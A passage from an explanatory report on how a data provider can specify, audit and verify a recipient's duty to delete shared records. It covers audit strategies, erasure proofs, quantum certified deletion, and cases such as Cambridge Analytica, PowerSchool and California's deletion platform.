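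Winsborough and colleagues propose recording responsibility while duties are being assigned, instead of reconstructing it after a failure. A policy determines whose duty counts as responsible for making another one possible, for example the earliest duty that does so. An organisation may choose its own policy, provided it always includes people whose duties are strictly necessary and leaves out people whose duties can have no effect. The earliest-duty policy would name Alice if she received her task first, which is wrong in the emergency case unless someone recorded Bob's promise. Winsborough and colleagues also note that responsibility does not entail fault.

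In the contractor's case, such a record would have to include the two duties and who assigned them, because that person made the deletion impossible.

### Duties that change before they end

The form obl(*s*, *a*, *O*, [*t*ₛ, *t*ₑ]) suits an act that someone performs once and completely. *Obligations and Their Interaction with Programs* (Dougherty, Fisler and Krishnamurthi, 2007) starts from duties that do not fit this form. A customer who owes a shop $10 may pay in instalments and never make a single payment of $10. The paper therefore treats a duty as an object with its own state, here the balance. A payment of *y* dollars changes the state from "owes *x*" to "owes *x* − *y*", and other actions do not change it. In another example, a developer passes a software bug to a colleague, and the duty to close the bug remains the same duty, but its record of who is responsible changes.

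In this model a duty is *discharged* once every possible continuation of events would satisfy it, and *violated* once none would. A duty with a deadline always ends in one of these two ways. Dougherty and colleagues also prove a converse. If a system has only finitely many possible next steps at each moment, and both fulfilment and breach of a duty always show at some point, then the duty is always discharged or violated by some fixed stage. A provider that wants a clear answer in every case in such a system therefore needs a duty with a deadline, even if the wording doesn't state one.

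When a duty has no deadline, they derive the closest rule whose breaches a monitor can detect. Suppose B must keep the record encrypted until B deletes it, but no deletion date is set. A monitor on B's machines can check for an unencrypted copy before the deletion, which is certainly a breach. But it can never report a breach if B keeps the encrypted record forever.

Dougherty and colleagues compared their model with the types of obligation in *Black's Law Dictionary*, a standard American legal reference. The model covers all but two of the 21 classes they consider relevant to modelling. It cannot split a duty into parts that different people owe, and it has no natural way to replace one duty with another. Both situations are common in practice. If A gives B another month, A should cancel the old duty and issue a new one. Otherwise, B will be in breach of the old deadline while complying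 with the new one.

The simpler form of Irwin and colleagues is enough for a single record. If A sends 500 records, or B may hand the work to a storage company, the duty also needs a running account of what remains to be done and who owes it.

### What the wording must contain

A's condition could now read: "Agency B must delete the record that A releases to it on 1 March, including all backups and extracts, between that day and the end of 30 May. B must ensure until then that someone with the necessary access can do so. The duty stays open while any copy remains, and B still owes it if a contractor does the work." The fault that follows from leaving out each part is different:

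| Part of the duty | If it is missing |
|---|---|
| Subject | B's staff, its contractor and the storage company can each say that the task was someone else's |
| Action | B can move the record to an archive and claim to have complied |
| Objects | B can delete the main file and keep a backup without a clear breach |
| Starting event | A and B may count the 90 days from different dates |
| Opening of the window | Nobody can say whether an early deletion counts |
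| Deadline | B is never late |
| Access needed to perform the duty | The duty may become impossible although nobody was negligent |
| Treatment of partial or delegated work | A cannot tell how much is outstanding or who owes it |

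## Making an unseen duty checkable

Clear wording settles what counts as a breach, but agency A still can't see whether agency B has deleted the record. Hilty and colleagues give this example to show how a provider can replace a duty it cannot observe with requirements it can check or carry out itself.

### Four classes of duty

Hilty and colleagues sort duties by how long they last and by whether the provider, A, can observe compliance. A bounded duty covers a fixed period, while a standing duty applies for as long as B has the data, or until some event with no fixed date. In their sense, A observes only its own actions and the messages it exchanges with others, and nothing else that happens at B.

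| | A can observe compliance | A cannot observe compliance |
|---|---|---|
| **Bounded** | B must pay a fee within a fixed number of days | B must delete the record within 90 days |
| **Standing** | B must request a fresh copy at least every 30 days | B must use the record only for statistics |

Whether a duty is observable can depend on who has to act. A can observe whether the duty to notify the citizen is met if A must send the letter, but not if B must.

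One sentence in an agreement can also contain duties of different classes. Hilty and colleagues discuss a second record and require that B's copy of it never be more than 30 days old. B cannot be responsible for whether A grants its requests, so they split the condition into two duties. B must ask for a new copy at least every 30 days, which A can observe because the requests come to A. B must also replace its old copy whenever a new one arrives, which A cannot observe, so B could file the new copies away and keep using the old one without A noticing.

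For the duties in the right-hand column, Hilty and colleagues propose three strategies: A reserves the right to audit B, B delivers evidence to A, or A confines the data to an environment that limits its use. They warn that the checkable replacement will probably not match the original duty exactly.

### Reserving the right to audit

Before the release, B signs a statement that A may have B's compliance investigated later. For a bounded duty, A can use this right once the deadline has passed. A standing duty has no deadline, so A investigates when it suspects a breach, and a clean result in March is no evidence that B complied in April. A pays the auditor's fee and the investigation causes B some disruption, but A does not have to audit every release.

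According to NHS England's *Data Sharing Audits*, an organisation must sign a framework contract and a data sharing agreement before it can access any data, and an audit team later checks whether it has kept to them. Audit clauses seem to be rare elsewhere. Only two of the health research agreements reviewed in *The anatomy of a data transfer agreement for health research* contained one. One of these gives the provider's representative access at all reasonable times to the recipient's results and related records. Without such a clause, a provider that suspects a breach has to rely on the recipient's goodwill.

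An auditor also needs something to inspect. *Proof-of-Retention* (2026) proposes contracts that require both the sender and the recipient to keep enough information for someone to verify each exchange afterwards. In the agencies' case, A would keep proof of what it sent and when, and B would keep a log of the deletion. The log must not reproduce the record, because B would then still hold the data it was obliged to delete.

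### Requiring the recipient to deliver evidence

A can instead make B responsible for producing the evidence, such as the result of an audit by a third party A trusts. B may have to supply it either once, before A grants access, or at regular intervals afterwards. Most of the cost then falls on B. A can see whether the evidence has arrived, but has to assume it is true.

Pretschner, Massacci and Hilty, in *Usage Control in Service-Oriented Architectures*, apply this idea to outsourcing, where a company sends sensitive data to a contractor for processing. They argue that contractors are reluctant to let a customer control their computers. Contractors are generally more willing to share information about what happens on those computers, though that can be sensitive too. The customer can therefore replace "delete the data within thirty days" with "confirm within thirty days that the deletion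 command has run", and lower the contractor's trust rating if no confirmation arrives.

They require that a breach of the new duty always imply a breach of the old one. Their example meets this requirement only if every deletion produces a confirmation that reaches the customer. If B deletes the record on day 20 and the confirmation gets lost, B has broken the new duty but not the old one. A should therefore treat a missing confirmation as a failure to report, and investigate before accusing B of keeping the record. They concede that a breach of the old duty does not always imply a breach of the new one. B could run the deletion command and confirm it while a backup survives, and it is difficult to decide what can count as proof of deletion.

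If software on B's side sends the evidence automatically, A has to trust that software. Hilty, Pretschner and colleagues, in *Monitors for Usage Control*, set three conditions:

- The reports match what really happens at the recipient, with nothing missing and nothing invented.
- Nobody tampers with the software that produces them.
- Nobody alters or blocks the reports on their way to the provider.

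They leave open how to guarantee this, though they consider monitoring useful even when only some of the conditions hold. For example, if B's connection is unreliable, the software can check compliance on B's side and send the result when it is next online. Neisse, Pretschner and Di Giacomo, in *A Trustworthy Usage Control Enforcement Framework*, later used trusted computing technology to make tampering detectable. That helps with the second condition, but even untampered software cannot report a copy on a machine it does not monitor.

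The provider also needs leverage if the evidence does not arrive. In *Attestream*, Oda (2026) describes a system for data sold as a continuing stream, such as daily sensor readings that buyers use to train models. After each delivery, the buyer has an agreed time, perhaps a day, to register a signed record of the model it has made from the data. If the buyer misses the deadline, a program on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, blocks the next delivery. Registering the record late does not restart deliveries; the provider has to decide whether to reinstate the buyer.

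Oda estimates that the records for one full round cost about $13 on the main Ethereum network and 13 cents on cheaper networks built on top of it. These figures come from a prototype on a local test network, and Oda is a co-inventor of the patented mechanism behind it. The program checks that the buyer has registered something, but not that the model exists, so a buyer that doesn't use the data can keep the stream open by registering junk, for roughly 4 cents a round on the cheaper networks. Oda suggests that the provider could spot-check the records, which would bring back the audit.

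Like the threat to refuse B's next request, this gives A no leverage if B needs only one record.

### Confining the data

A can also keep the data in an environment that restricts what B can do with it, such as a workspace on A's server or rights-management software on B's machines. Of the three strategies, only this one prevents breaches instead of detecting them. Someone has to build and run the environment, B has to agree to work in it, and A has to assume that the data cannot get out.

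Hilty and colleagues doubt that last assumption, because anyone can re-record data once the environment has displayed or played it. They think confinement can at least support the other two strategies, since it can stop careless breaches. Preventing an honest recipient from forwarding a file by mistake takes weaker barriers than stopping someone who is determined to copy it.

Confinement also does little to enforce a duty about purpose. The environment can limit B's statisticians to statistical software, but it cannot control what they do with a figure they remember. Pretschner and colleagues add that in outsourcing, full control over the recipient's systems may be impossible, impractical or too expensive, and is sometimes unnecessary.

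### When the later holders are unknown

A ban on passing data on is especially hard to check. As Hilty and colleagues note, A may be unable to audit everyone who could have received the data. Evidence from B does not solve this, because B's logs cover only transfers through B's own systems, and B may not know where the data went next. Confining the data also fails if someone at B re-records it.

Even a known later holder can be difficult to hold to a duty, because A's agreement is only with B, who passed on the data. Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022) describes how local health commissioners let Virgin Care, a private company, receive identifiable patient data without permission from NHS Digital, which controlled access. Virgin Care kept NHS Digital's auditors out for several weeks and refused to delete the data.

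A provider can mark each recipient's copy so that a leaked copy can be traced to the recipient who leaked it. Oda tested this in a simulation with 50 buyers, each of whom received location data with the coordinates shifted differently, typically by about 55 metres. When a leaker published 40 rows and tried to hide the mark with random errors twice as large, the method still identified the right buyer in 97% of trials. This would not work well for a single citizen's record, because the record is only one row and A cannot alter a date of birth or a tax figure without making it wrong. A would also have to find the leaked copy first, and the mark would identify only B, not the people who received the data from B.

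Some duties can't be made checkable by any of the three strategies. Pretschner, Hilty and Basin (2006), in *Distributed Usage Control*, conclude that the provider can only trust the recipient to fulfil these. The provider can ask for a commitment and perhaps send reminders, but it has to decide whether that is enough before releasing the data.

### The 90-day deletion, step by step

Hilty and colleagues work through the audit strategy for the duty to delete. Time in their model runs in steps of one day, and they write the duty as

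@B[F≤90 del(*record*)]

where @B means "from B's point of view" and F≤90 means "at some point in the next 90 days". The action del(*record*) means that B keeps no copy at all.

They replace this duty with a goal that concerns A's response:

@B[G≤90 ¬del(*record*)] ⇒ @A[X90 F≤30 penalise(*B*)]

Here G≤90 means "throughout the next 90 days" and X90 means "90 days from now". If B goes 90 days without deleting the record, A must penalise B within the following 30 days. This goal is already weaker than the original, because it still holds if B keeps the record and takes the penalty.

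A then needs a procedure that achieves the goal. B first accepts the audit and the penalty, in addition to the duty itself. On day 90, A decides whether to investigate, either at random or because it has grounds for suspicion. In practice, A should wait until day 90 is over, since B may still delete the record that evening. If A decides to investigate, it sends a request to an independent auditor. The auditor replies on day 91, and if it reports a breach, A applies the penalty on day 92.

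| Day | Event | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | B signs its acceptance of the audit and the penalty | B, but A can withhold the record until B signs |
| 0 | A releases the record | A |
| 0–90 | B deletes the record or keeps it | B |
| 90 | A requests an audit, if it has decided to investigate | A |
| 91 | The auditor reports a breach if B has not deleted the record | The auditor |
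| 92 | A penalises B if the auditor has reported a breach | A |

The table shows what A enforces: B's signature, which is a provision, and the audit request and penalty, which are A's own actions. These give A a right to check and to penalise, but they do not guarantee the deletion. Pretschner and colleagues compare this to a traffic-light camera, which lets the police fine drivers who run a red light but cannot stop the cars.

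### What the auditor must be able to do

The procedure depends on an assumption that Hilty and colleagues state as a formula: if A requests an audit and B has not deleted the record in the past 90 days, the auditor reports a breach one day later. For this to hold, the auditor must accept every request, get into B's premises and systems, recognise every surviving copy and reply on time.

The formula rules out missed breaches but not false alarms. An auditor who reported a breach every time would satisfy it, and A would then penalise B for records that B had deleted. Even a 1% rate of false alarms would lead A to impose about five undeserved penalties over 500 cases in which B complied. B should therefore insist on a chance to contest the result.

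Real audits are also slower and less clear-cut than the audit in the formula. NHS England may record a breach of the agreement because an organisation stores data at a different secure location from the one it named, and the remedy can be to amend the agreement. If the organisation cannot produce an important document in time, the auditors check the document in a later review. A has until day 120 to apply the penalty, so A could give the auditor three weeks instead of one day and still meet the goal.

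Auditors cannot always see everything either. *Data sharing remote audit MAC Clinical* describes an audit of a company that held NHS data, in which the auditors conducted their interviews by video. The scope included data destruction, but the report lists "limited visibility of physical controls" as a restriction, so an auditor on a video call could easily miss a disk in a drawer.

The most serious gap is that B can refuse to let the auditor in. Hilty and colleagues assume that B will cooperate because it agreed to the audit beforehand, but B could break that agreement just as it could break its agreement to delete the record. Under their rule, A penalises B only after the auditor reports a breach. An auditor who is still shut out on day 91 may have nothing to report, in which case B escapes the penalty.

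A can close this gap by reversing the default. The agreement could provide that, once A has requested an audit, B owes the penalty unless the auditor confirms the deletion by day 110. B then has a reason to let the auditor in. B also bears the risk that the auditor is slow or ill, so the agreement should allow B to call in a substitute from an agreed list.

### Audits at random

The procedure achieves the goal only if A investigates every case in which B has failed to delete the record. A record that stays on B's disk after day 90 gives no outward sign that would prompt an audit, so A can be certain of investigating all these cases only if it audits every release. If A audits a random sample to save money, some breaches will go without a penalty, and the goal will fail for those releases. Hilty and colleagues therefore regard the result as only an approximation of the original policy.

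How rough the approximation is depends on the size of the sample and the skill of the auditor. The following calculation is not taken from any of the works named here. Suppose A selects each release for audit with probability *a*, and the auditor notices a breach with probability *d*. A catches a given breach only if both happen, so the chance is *ad*, and the chance of missing it is 1 − *ad*. If B fails to delete *b* records and the outcomes are independent, the chance that A catches at least one breach is

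1 − (1 − *ad*)^*b*

With an auditor who notices 80% of breaches, the results are:

| Share of releases audited | 1 breach | 5 breaches | 10 breaches | 20 breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 34% | 57% | 81% |
| 25% | 20% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 40% | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 100% | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Small samples are therefore much better at exposing a recipient that habitually keeps records than at finding a single lapse. With a 10% sample and 20 breaches, A has an 81% chance of catching at least one. On average it catches only 1.6 of the 20, and B keeps the other records on its disks without a penalty. But even one discovery gives A grounds to audit B's other releases.

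The table is too optimistic if the auditor's mistakes have a common cause. For example, B might keep all its old records on a server that the auditor does not know about. If there is a 20% chance that the auditor misses every breach for such a reason, and the auditor otherwise notices every breach in the sample, the chance of catching at least one of 20 breaches with a 10% sample falls from 81% to 70%. Auditing more releases cannot raise that chance above 80%. A different auditor or method would then help more than a larger sample.

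Random audits may also prevent breaches they would not have caught, if the threat of a penalty persuades B to delete its records. Hilty and colleagues leave aside whether the threat works because that depends on the parties. *Audit Games* (2013) treats auditing as a game between, for example, a hospital and an employee who looks at patients' records when it benefits him. Inspections cost the hospital money, and the employee takes them into account.

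Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, analyse a similar problem in which people may make false claims to obtain a benefit. In their model, someone who makes a false claim can expect to receive

payment − (probability of an audit × penalty)

and lies if this is more than the truth would bring. Applied to the agencies, B has a reason to keep the record if its value to B exceeds the expected penalty. Das and colleagues assume that every audit exposes a false claim. With a less reliable auditor, A has to replace the probability of an audit with *ad*, which is 8% for a 10% sample and an auditor who notices 80% of breaches. Under their assumptions, the auditing party gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets its audit rates, so A could fix its rate in the agreement.

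The calculation also assumes that A will impose the penalty. Pretschner and colleagues expect contractors to keep their promises for fear of contractual penalties and loss of reputation. NHS Digital's audits found breaches at hundreds of organisations over seven years, but according to Medical Xpress, none had its access to the data restricted as a result.

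## Checking that data was deleted

When agency B tells agency A that it has deleted the citizen's record, it is claiming that no copy remains anywhere, whether in the main file, the backups, the extracts, a statistician's laptop or the storage company's spare disks. A can confirm that B notified the citizen by finding one letter, but nothing it could find would confirm a deletion in the same way.

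B can offer four kinds of evidence, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Evidence | What A learns | What may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Signed certificate | Someone at B has taken responsibility for the claim | Any copy the signatory overlooked or concealed |
| Deletion log | A deletion command ran on a certain system at a certain time | Copies on other systems, and data the command did not physically remove |
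| Inspection | An inspector searched certain machines and found no copy | Copies on machines the inspector did not see, or in a form the inspector did not recognise |
| Cryptographic proof | A certain device or message no longer holds the data | Copies that B made beforehand, if the data allowed copying |

Stronger evidence of deletion is harder to fake but covers less. B can certify that no copy exists anywhere, though only B's reputation supports that claim. A cryptographic proof can give near certainty, but only about one device or one message.

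A log can accurately record a deletion even though the data is still on the device. Phones and solid-state drives use flash memory, which usually writes new data to a fresh block and marks the old block as invalid, so the old contents can remain after the file disappears from view. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable check is to read every physical block and look for personal information, but the time and cost make this impractical.

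### Filling the memory with random data

In a *proof of secure erasure*, the party doing the checking, called the verifier, makes the device fill its whole memory with other data. This leaves no room for the old data, so the verifier doesn't have to search for it. Perito and Tsudik introduced the earliest software-based protocol of this kind in 2010. As *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) describes it, the verifier sends the device a fresh random value as large as the device's memory. In the simplest version, the device then sends the value back.

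Suppose A has lent B a sensor with 64 kilobytes (524,288 bits) of writable memory and wants to be sure that no old readings remain on it. A fills the memory by sending the sensor 524,288 random bits, then asks for them back and compares. If the sensor has kept 20 bits of old data, it has room for only 524,268 bits of information about the new value, so its chance of returning the whole value correctly is at most 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. If it has kept a 100-byte (800-bit) record, the chance is at most 1 in 2⁸⁰⁰.

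*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) expresses the goal as a condition on two variables, *V*ₘₑₘ in the verifier's memory and *P*ₘₑₘ in the device's. Every successful run must include a step at which

*V*ₘₑₘ = *P*ₘₑₘ and the size of *V*ₘₑₘ equals the device's writable memory

A therefore has to know the true size of the memory. If the sensor has 72 kilobytes instead of 64, it can keep 8 kilobytes of old readings without affecting its answer. A must also send the last bit before it accepts any reply, or the sensor could return each bit as it arrives and store none of them.

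The sensor must not have outside help either. If it can reach another computer, it can forward the random bits there, leave its own memory untouched and fetch the bits when A asks for them. Most software-based protocols therefore assume that the device is isolated while the check runs. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that assume only that communication with the outside helper is relatively slow. Some erasure protocols use a related technique called distance bounding, in which the verifier times the device's replies, since a reply that relies on a distant helper arrives too late.

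Checking a large memory is also slow. If B's file server holds 10 terabytes, the random value would take about 22 hours to arrive over a one-gigabit connection and as long again to return. In 2011, Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs proposed sending only a short random value, from which the device must compute and store a much larger set of labels. The security proofs for such protocols treat a hash function, which scrambles data into a short code, as perfectly random.

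Either way, B would lose everything else on the server. The method suits a small device that comes back at the end of a contract, when A wants its whole memory empty. It also doesn't reveal whether someone at B made a copy on day 10.

### Why ordinary files leave no proof

No exchange of ordinary messages can rule out that earlier copy. Suppose a protocol let an honest B convince A that the record is gone. A dishonest B could copy the record to a memory stick, put the stick in a drawer and then follow the protocol exactly, including deleting the original. A would receive the same messages as from an honest B, because the stick plays no part in them. A therefore cannot accept the honest B without also accepting the dishonest one. Harder questions do not help, since B can answer them all truthfully from the machine that held the original.

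Encryption only partly solves this problem. If A encrypts the record before sending it and keeps the key, B cannot read it, but B can still copy the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak.

The argument depends on B being able to copy the data without changing the original. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, avoid this by encoding data in quantum states, which nobody can generally copy. They compare the result to a locked safe. If Bob returns the safe before learning the key, he cannot get at the contents, even if he learns the key later.

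### How certified deletion works

A quantum bit, or qubit, can carry an ordinary bit in two ways, here called upright and diagonal. Reading a qubit in the way the sender wrote it gives the right bit. Reading it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the original bit. A simplified scheme, based on a theorem that *Certified-Everlasting Quantum NIZK Proofs* (2025) restates, uses this to protect one bit of a message:

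1. A prepares a row of qubits that carry random bits, some upright and some diagonal, and hides from B which are which.
2. A adds up the upright bits, keeping only whether the sum is even (0) or odd (1). It flips the message bit if the sum is odd, and sends the result along with the qubits.
3. To read the message, B needs the list of upright positions. It reads those qubits, works out the sum and undoes the flip.
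4. To delete the message, B reads every qubit diagonally and sends A the results. A checks those for the diagonal qubits against its own notes.

For example, suppose four qubits carry the bits 1, 0, 0 and 1, with qubits 1 and 3 upright and qubits 2 and 4 diagonal. The upright bits add up to 1, so A flips a message bit of 1 to 0 and sends that. If B deletes honestly, it gets 0 and 1 for the diagonal qubits, which A accepts, and random results for the upright ones, so nobody can recover the sum from them. If B reads all the qubits as upright to save the message, its answers for qubits 2 and 4 are random and pass A's check only one time in four. With 100 diagonal qubits, the chance of passing is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

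*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) explains that in Broadbent and Islam's scheme, the message stays hidden after deletion even if B later obtains the key. Khurana and Bartusek went further with encryption that, after deletion, hides the message even from someone with unlimited computing power.

Certified deletion protects only data that B has never read. Once B's statisticians have decrypted the record, they can save it as an ordinary file, and A again cannot tell whether a copy remains on a memory stick. Certified deletion would therefore be more useful if B were a company storing the data rather than a user of it. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) gives the example of a person who uploads encrypted data to a quantum cloud server. Broadbent and Islam consider their scheme feasible with current technology because the honest parties only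 need to prepare and measure single qubits. But a storage company would also have to keep the qubits intact for as long as it held the data, which in A's case could be 90 days.

Recent schemes need fewer qubits and let more people check the deletion. The simplified scheme uses a row of qubits for each bit, so at 200 qubits a bit, a one-kilobyte record would take about 1.6 million. In the schemes of *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (2026), the number of qubits grows only in proportion to the length of the message. The paper also adds a quantum form of digital signature that lets anyone with a public key check the deletion, so the citizen or a regulator could check B's certificate, just as A could. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (2025) relies on a similar theorem for another family of quantum states. These are mathematical constructions with security proofs, and they give A no way to check the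 ordinary files on B's servers.

### Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

Most providers therefore still rely on certificates of deletion, as Facebook did. In 2014, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality-quiz app to collect data on Facebook users and their friends. His company sold some of the data to SCL Elections, the parent company of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Facebook learned of this in December 2015 and asked for the data to be deleted.

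In January 2016, Cambridge Analytica replied that it had deleted "the data we received from Dr Kogan". Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica ‘Retained Facebook Data Derivatives’*, citing *The Observer*, notes that Facebook's request had covered everything derived from its platform. The reply therefore left out any predictive models the company had built from the data. This gives A a reason to compare, word for word, what a deletion certificate covers with what the agreement covers.

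Alexander Nix, a director of SCL, signed the fuller certificate on or around 3 April 2017, stating that the data was "permanently deleted and destroyed from both active and redundant storage". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, later used e-mails and interviews to reconstruct what had happened. In a letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that staff had run keyword searches in early 2016 to find and delete the data. Around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts to delete more of it from linked databases and backup files, including a database called "kogan_import". Some of the data therefore still existed more than a year after the first assurance. As scrutiny of the company grew, its staff were confused about how well the deletion had worked.

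The ICO learned of the case in February 2018 through a former employee, Christopher Wylie, not through any check on the certificates. On 7 March, it demanded access to the company's premises. The company missed the deadline and offered an alternative that the ICO found unacceptable. On 23 March, investigators obtained a warrant and searched the offices. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) records that they seized servers that were no longer connected to the company's systems. The inspection the company had offered would have missed these servers.

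The same report mentions evidence that other parties had received copies of some or all of the data, which "potentially" called the accuracy of the certificates into question. "Potentially" is justified because a copy at another organisation does not prove that SCL had kept one. Inspectors also have to identify the data they find. The ICO reviewed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and found data in private Gmail accounts as well as on servers, but it could not always tell whether this data had come from Kogan's app.

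The ICO fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018. It found, among other failings, that Facebook had not done enough after December 2015 to ensure that those who held the data deleted it, according to DataIQ's *ICO confirms maximum £500,000 fine for Facebook*. Facebook later agreed to pay without admitting liability. At the time of the fine, it was still hoping for access to Cambridge Analytica's servers so that it could audit the data, as Good Morning America reported. (The ICO had asked it to pause some of its own audits during the investigation.)

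Regulators then relied on similar promises. The ICO required the people and organisations it had contacted to certify that they had deleted their copies. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Approves Settlement With Former Cambridge Analytica CEO* (2019) reports that in December 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, approved a settlement that required Nix and Kogan to delete the data. Nix had certified more than two and a half years earlier that it was gone.

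### A ransom for deletion

PowerSchool, an American company whose software holds student records, had less to rely on than Facebook. In December 2024, an attacker used a stolen login to copy data on students and teachers. In the following days, PowerSchool paid a ransom in exchange for a promise to delete the data. It then told the affected schools that it had observed the deletion and expected no further spread, according to *PowerSchool paid a hacker’s extortion demand* (Dissent, 2025). Whiteboard Advisors, an education consultancy, reports that PowerSchool had received a video of the hackers deleting some of the data.

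In May 2025, schools began to receive new ransom demands. The Toronto District School Board told parents it had learned that "the data was not destroyed" when one of these demands arrived, according to CPO Magazine. PowerSchool believed the data came from the December theft. A company spokesperson told the publisher of Cybersecurity Dive that the extortionists had by then contacted four school districts. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *PowerSchool Admits Ransom Payment Amid Fresh Extortion Demands*, the company said it had always known the attacker might keep the data "despite assurances and evidence".

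A video can show one copy being deleted, but the hackers could have made another before they started filming. PowerSchool had also paid in full before it needed the hackers to keep their promise, and it had no contract to enforce. A is in a better position because B is a public agency that A can identify, audit and penalise.

Neither case shows how often deletion certificates are false. Both became public because someone came forward or used a surviving copy, and a copy that nobody reports or uses would not be discovered this way. A therefore cannot treat years without an incident as evidence that its recipients have deleted their data.

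### What European regulators found

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which Europe's data protection authorities work together, chose the GDPR's right to erasure as the topic of its 2025 joint enforcement action. The right has exceptions, such as a legal duty to keep the data. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers*, adopted on 10 February 2026, combines the findings of 32 authorities.

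Those authorities contacted 7,943 organisations, and 764 replied. Most of the authorities used a questionnaire to gather facts. Nine opened or continued formal investigations, which covered only a few organisations each. The findings therefore rest largely on what organisations reported about themselves. They may also be too favourable, since the EDPB suggests that some organisations did not reply because they had no deletion procedure or feared an investigation.

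Even so, the answers showed that organisations left data behind in many ways. Half of the authorities raised concerns about backups. Many organisations excluded backups from deletion by default, and some waited for a new backup to overwrite the old one. Others claimed to have anonymised the data when they had only masked part of it or replaced names with codes. Some closed a person's user account but kept the data in their internal systems. One organisation assumed that the right did not apply to e-mails.

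The EDPB accepts that deleting one person's data from a backup may not always be advisable, because the change could damage the backup. In that case, the organisation should keep track of the deletion requests and apply them again if it restores the system. A should ask B for the same commitment. Otherwise, B could delete the record on day 80, restore an old backup after a crash on day 120 and have the record again without anyone noticing.

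The EDPB also recommends that organisations verify each deletion and be able to demonstrate it. It mentions software that automatically records each deletion as an example of good practice. An auditor can start from these records.

Enforcement often begins with a complaint. The Finnish authority, for example, fined a parking company €75,000 for failings that included keeping data it no longer needed, and a court later reduced the fine to €70,000. A person can complain when an organisation refuses or ignores a request, but is unlikely to discover a forgotten backup. Most of the organisations that answered had received no deletion requests in the previous two years.

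### California's deletion platform

California has set deadlines for data brokers, companies that sell personal data they did not collect directly from the people concerned. Its Delete Act created the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), run by the state's privacy agency, CalPrivacy. One request on DROP reaches every registered broker, and there are more than 500, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation.

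Residents have been able to submit requests since 1 January 2026, and since 1 August brokers have had to collect them at least once every 45 days. Published accounts differ on how long a broker then has to act. Frankfurt Kurnit, a law firm, gives 45 days, while Mondaq, a website for legal commentary, gives 90 days from collection. Even with the shorter period, a request submitted just after a broker has collected requests could wait 45 days for collection and another 45 for deletion.

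According to DataGrail, which sells privacy software, the broker reports one of four results for each request: it has deleted the record, opted the person out of sale, found the record exempt or found no record. Both the requests and the reports go through CalPrivacy's own platform. Like A with B's monthly report, the agency can notice a missing report but cannot tell whether one is accurate. "Not found" is especially hard to check, because a broker that searches badly gives the same answer as one that has no record.

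Brokers seem to have been slow to start processing requests. Clym, another software vendor, cites a report that only about 30% of registered brokers were doing so in the first week. The figure is second-hand, and some of the others may not yet have been late, since brokers have 45 days between visits. The penalty for failing to process requests is $200 per day for each consumer, according to Manatt's *California’s First-of-Its-Kind Data Deletion Platform Goes Live*. A broker that ignored 1,000 requests for 30 days past the deadline could owe $6 million.

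The law firm Fenwick explains that brokers must also keep a "suppression list" of people who have asked for deletion, so that they do not collect the same data again. An auditor who finds a person's details on this list has therefore not found a breach, unless the list holds more than the broker needs to recognise that person.

From 1 January 2028, brokers must have an independent audit every three years. They must keep the audit report for six years and give it to CalPrivacy within five business days of a request. CalPrivacy's board formally began writing the audit rules on 7 August 2026, according to the law firm Freshfields. The rules will have to deal with brokers' reports that are more than a year old by the time an auditor sees them. If a broker reported "not found" in September 2026 and has since deleted the record in a routine clear-out, the auditor may be unable to tell that the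 report was wrong.

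## Automating and monitoring duties

An audit may examine a deletion that was due more than a year earlier. Software can respond on the due date, either by carrying out the duty or by reporting that nobody has done so. It needs control over the machine that holds the data to carry out the duty, but only a reliable account of what happens on that machine to report a breach.

### Obligations in XACML

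XACML splits the reference monitor into two components. A *policy decision point* compares each request with the policies, and a *policy enforcement point* carries out the decision. The decision point can attach obligations to its decision, which the enforcement point must then fulfill.

Suppose a statistician asks agency A's server for the citizen's record. A's policy permits this, provided that the server writes a log entry and e-mails the citizen. The decision point returns "permit" with the two obligations. The enforcement point may open the record only if it can interpret and carry out both obligations, and will do so. If it cannot send e-mail, it must refuse the request.

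The standard doesn't define a list of obligations, so whoever writes the policy and whoever runs the enforcement point have to agree on what an obligation such as "notify" means. Version 3.0 also lets a policy attach *advice*, which the enforcement point may ignore. A provider should check that a product treats its duties as obligations, not advice.

XACML obligations accompany an access decision. This works for duties that can be carried out at that time, such as writing a log entry, but deleting a file 90 days later requires more than the standard provides. The software must store the pending duty, track the time and be able to delete the file.

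### Applying the GDPR by software

Researchers at ETH Zurich have built software that can do all of this and applied it to the GDPR. In 2023, Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Enforcing the GDPR*, argued that audits and fines after the event were unlikely to bring about compliance on a large scale. Organisations had incurred almost €3 billion in fines since July 2018, yet violations were still widespread. (Lawyers use "enforcement" for such action against violations. Computer scientists, as Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024), in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*, point out, mean preventing them.)

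The 2023 system translates central parts of the law into rules about events. It can block the use of data and cause its deletion. It can also make an application correct data, give a person access to data, or tell other holders that it has erased data.

When someone enters data into an application, the system gives the data a unique tag. Anything the application computes from the data inherits the tag, so the system can tell which stored values depend on that person's input. This would help with derived data, which Cambridge Analytica's first assurance to Facebook left out. But the tags work only in applications written in a special Python-like language and run inside the researchers' own environment, so they do not follow a file that someone copies to a memory stick.

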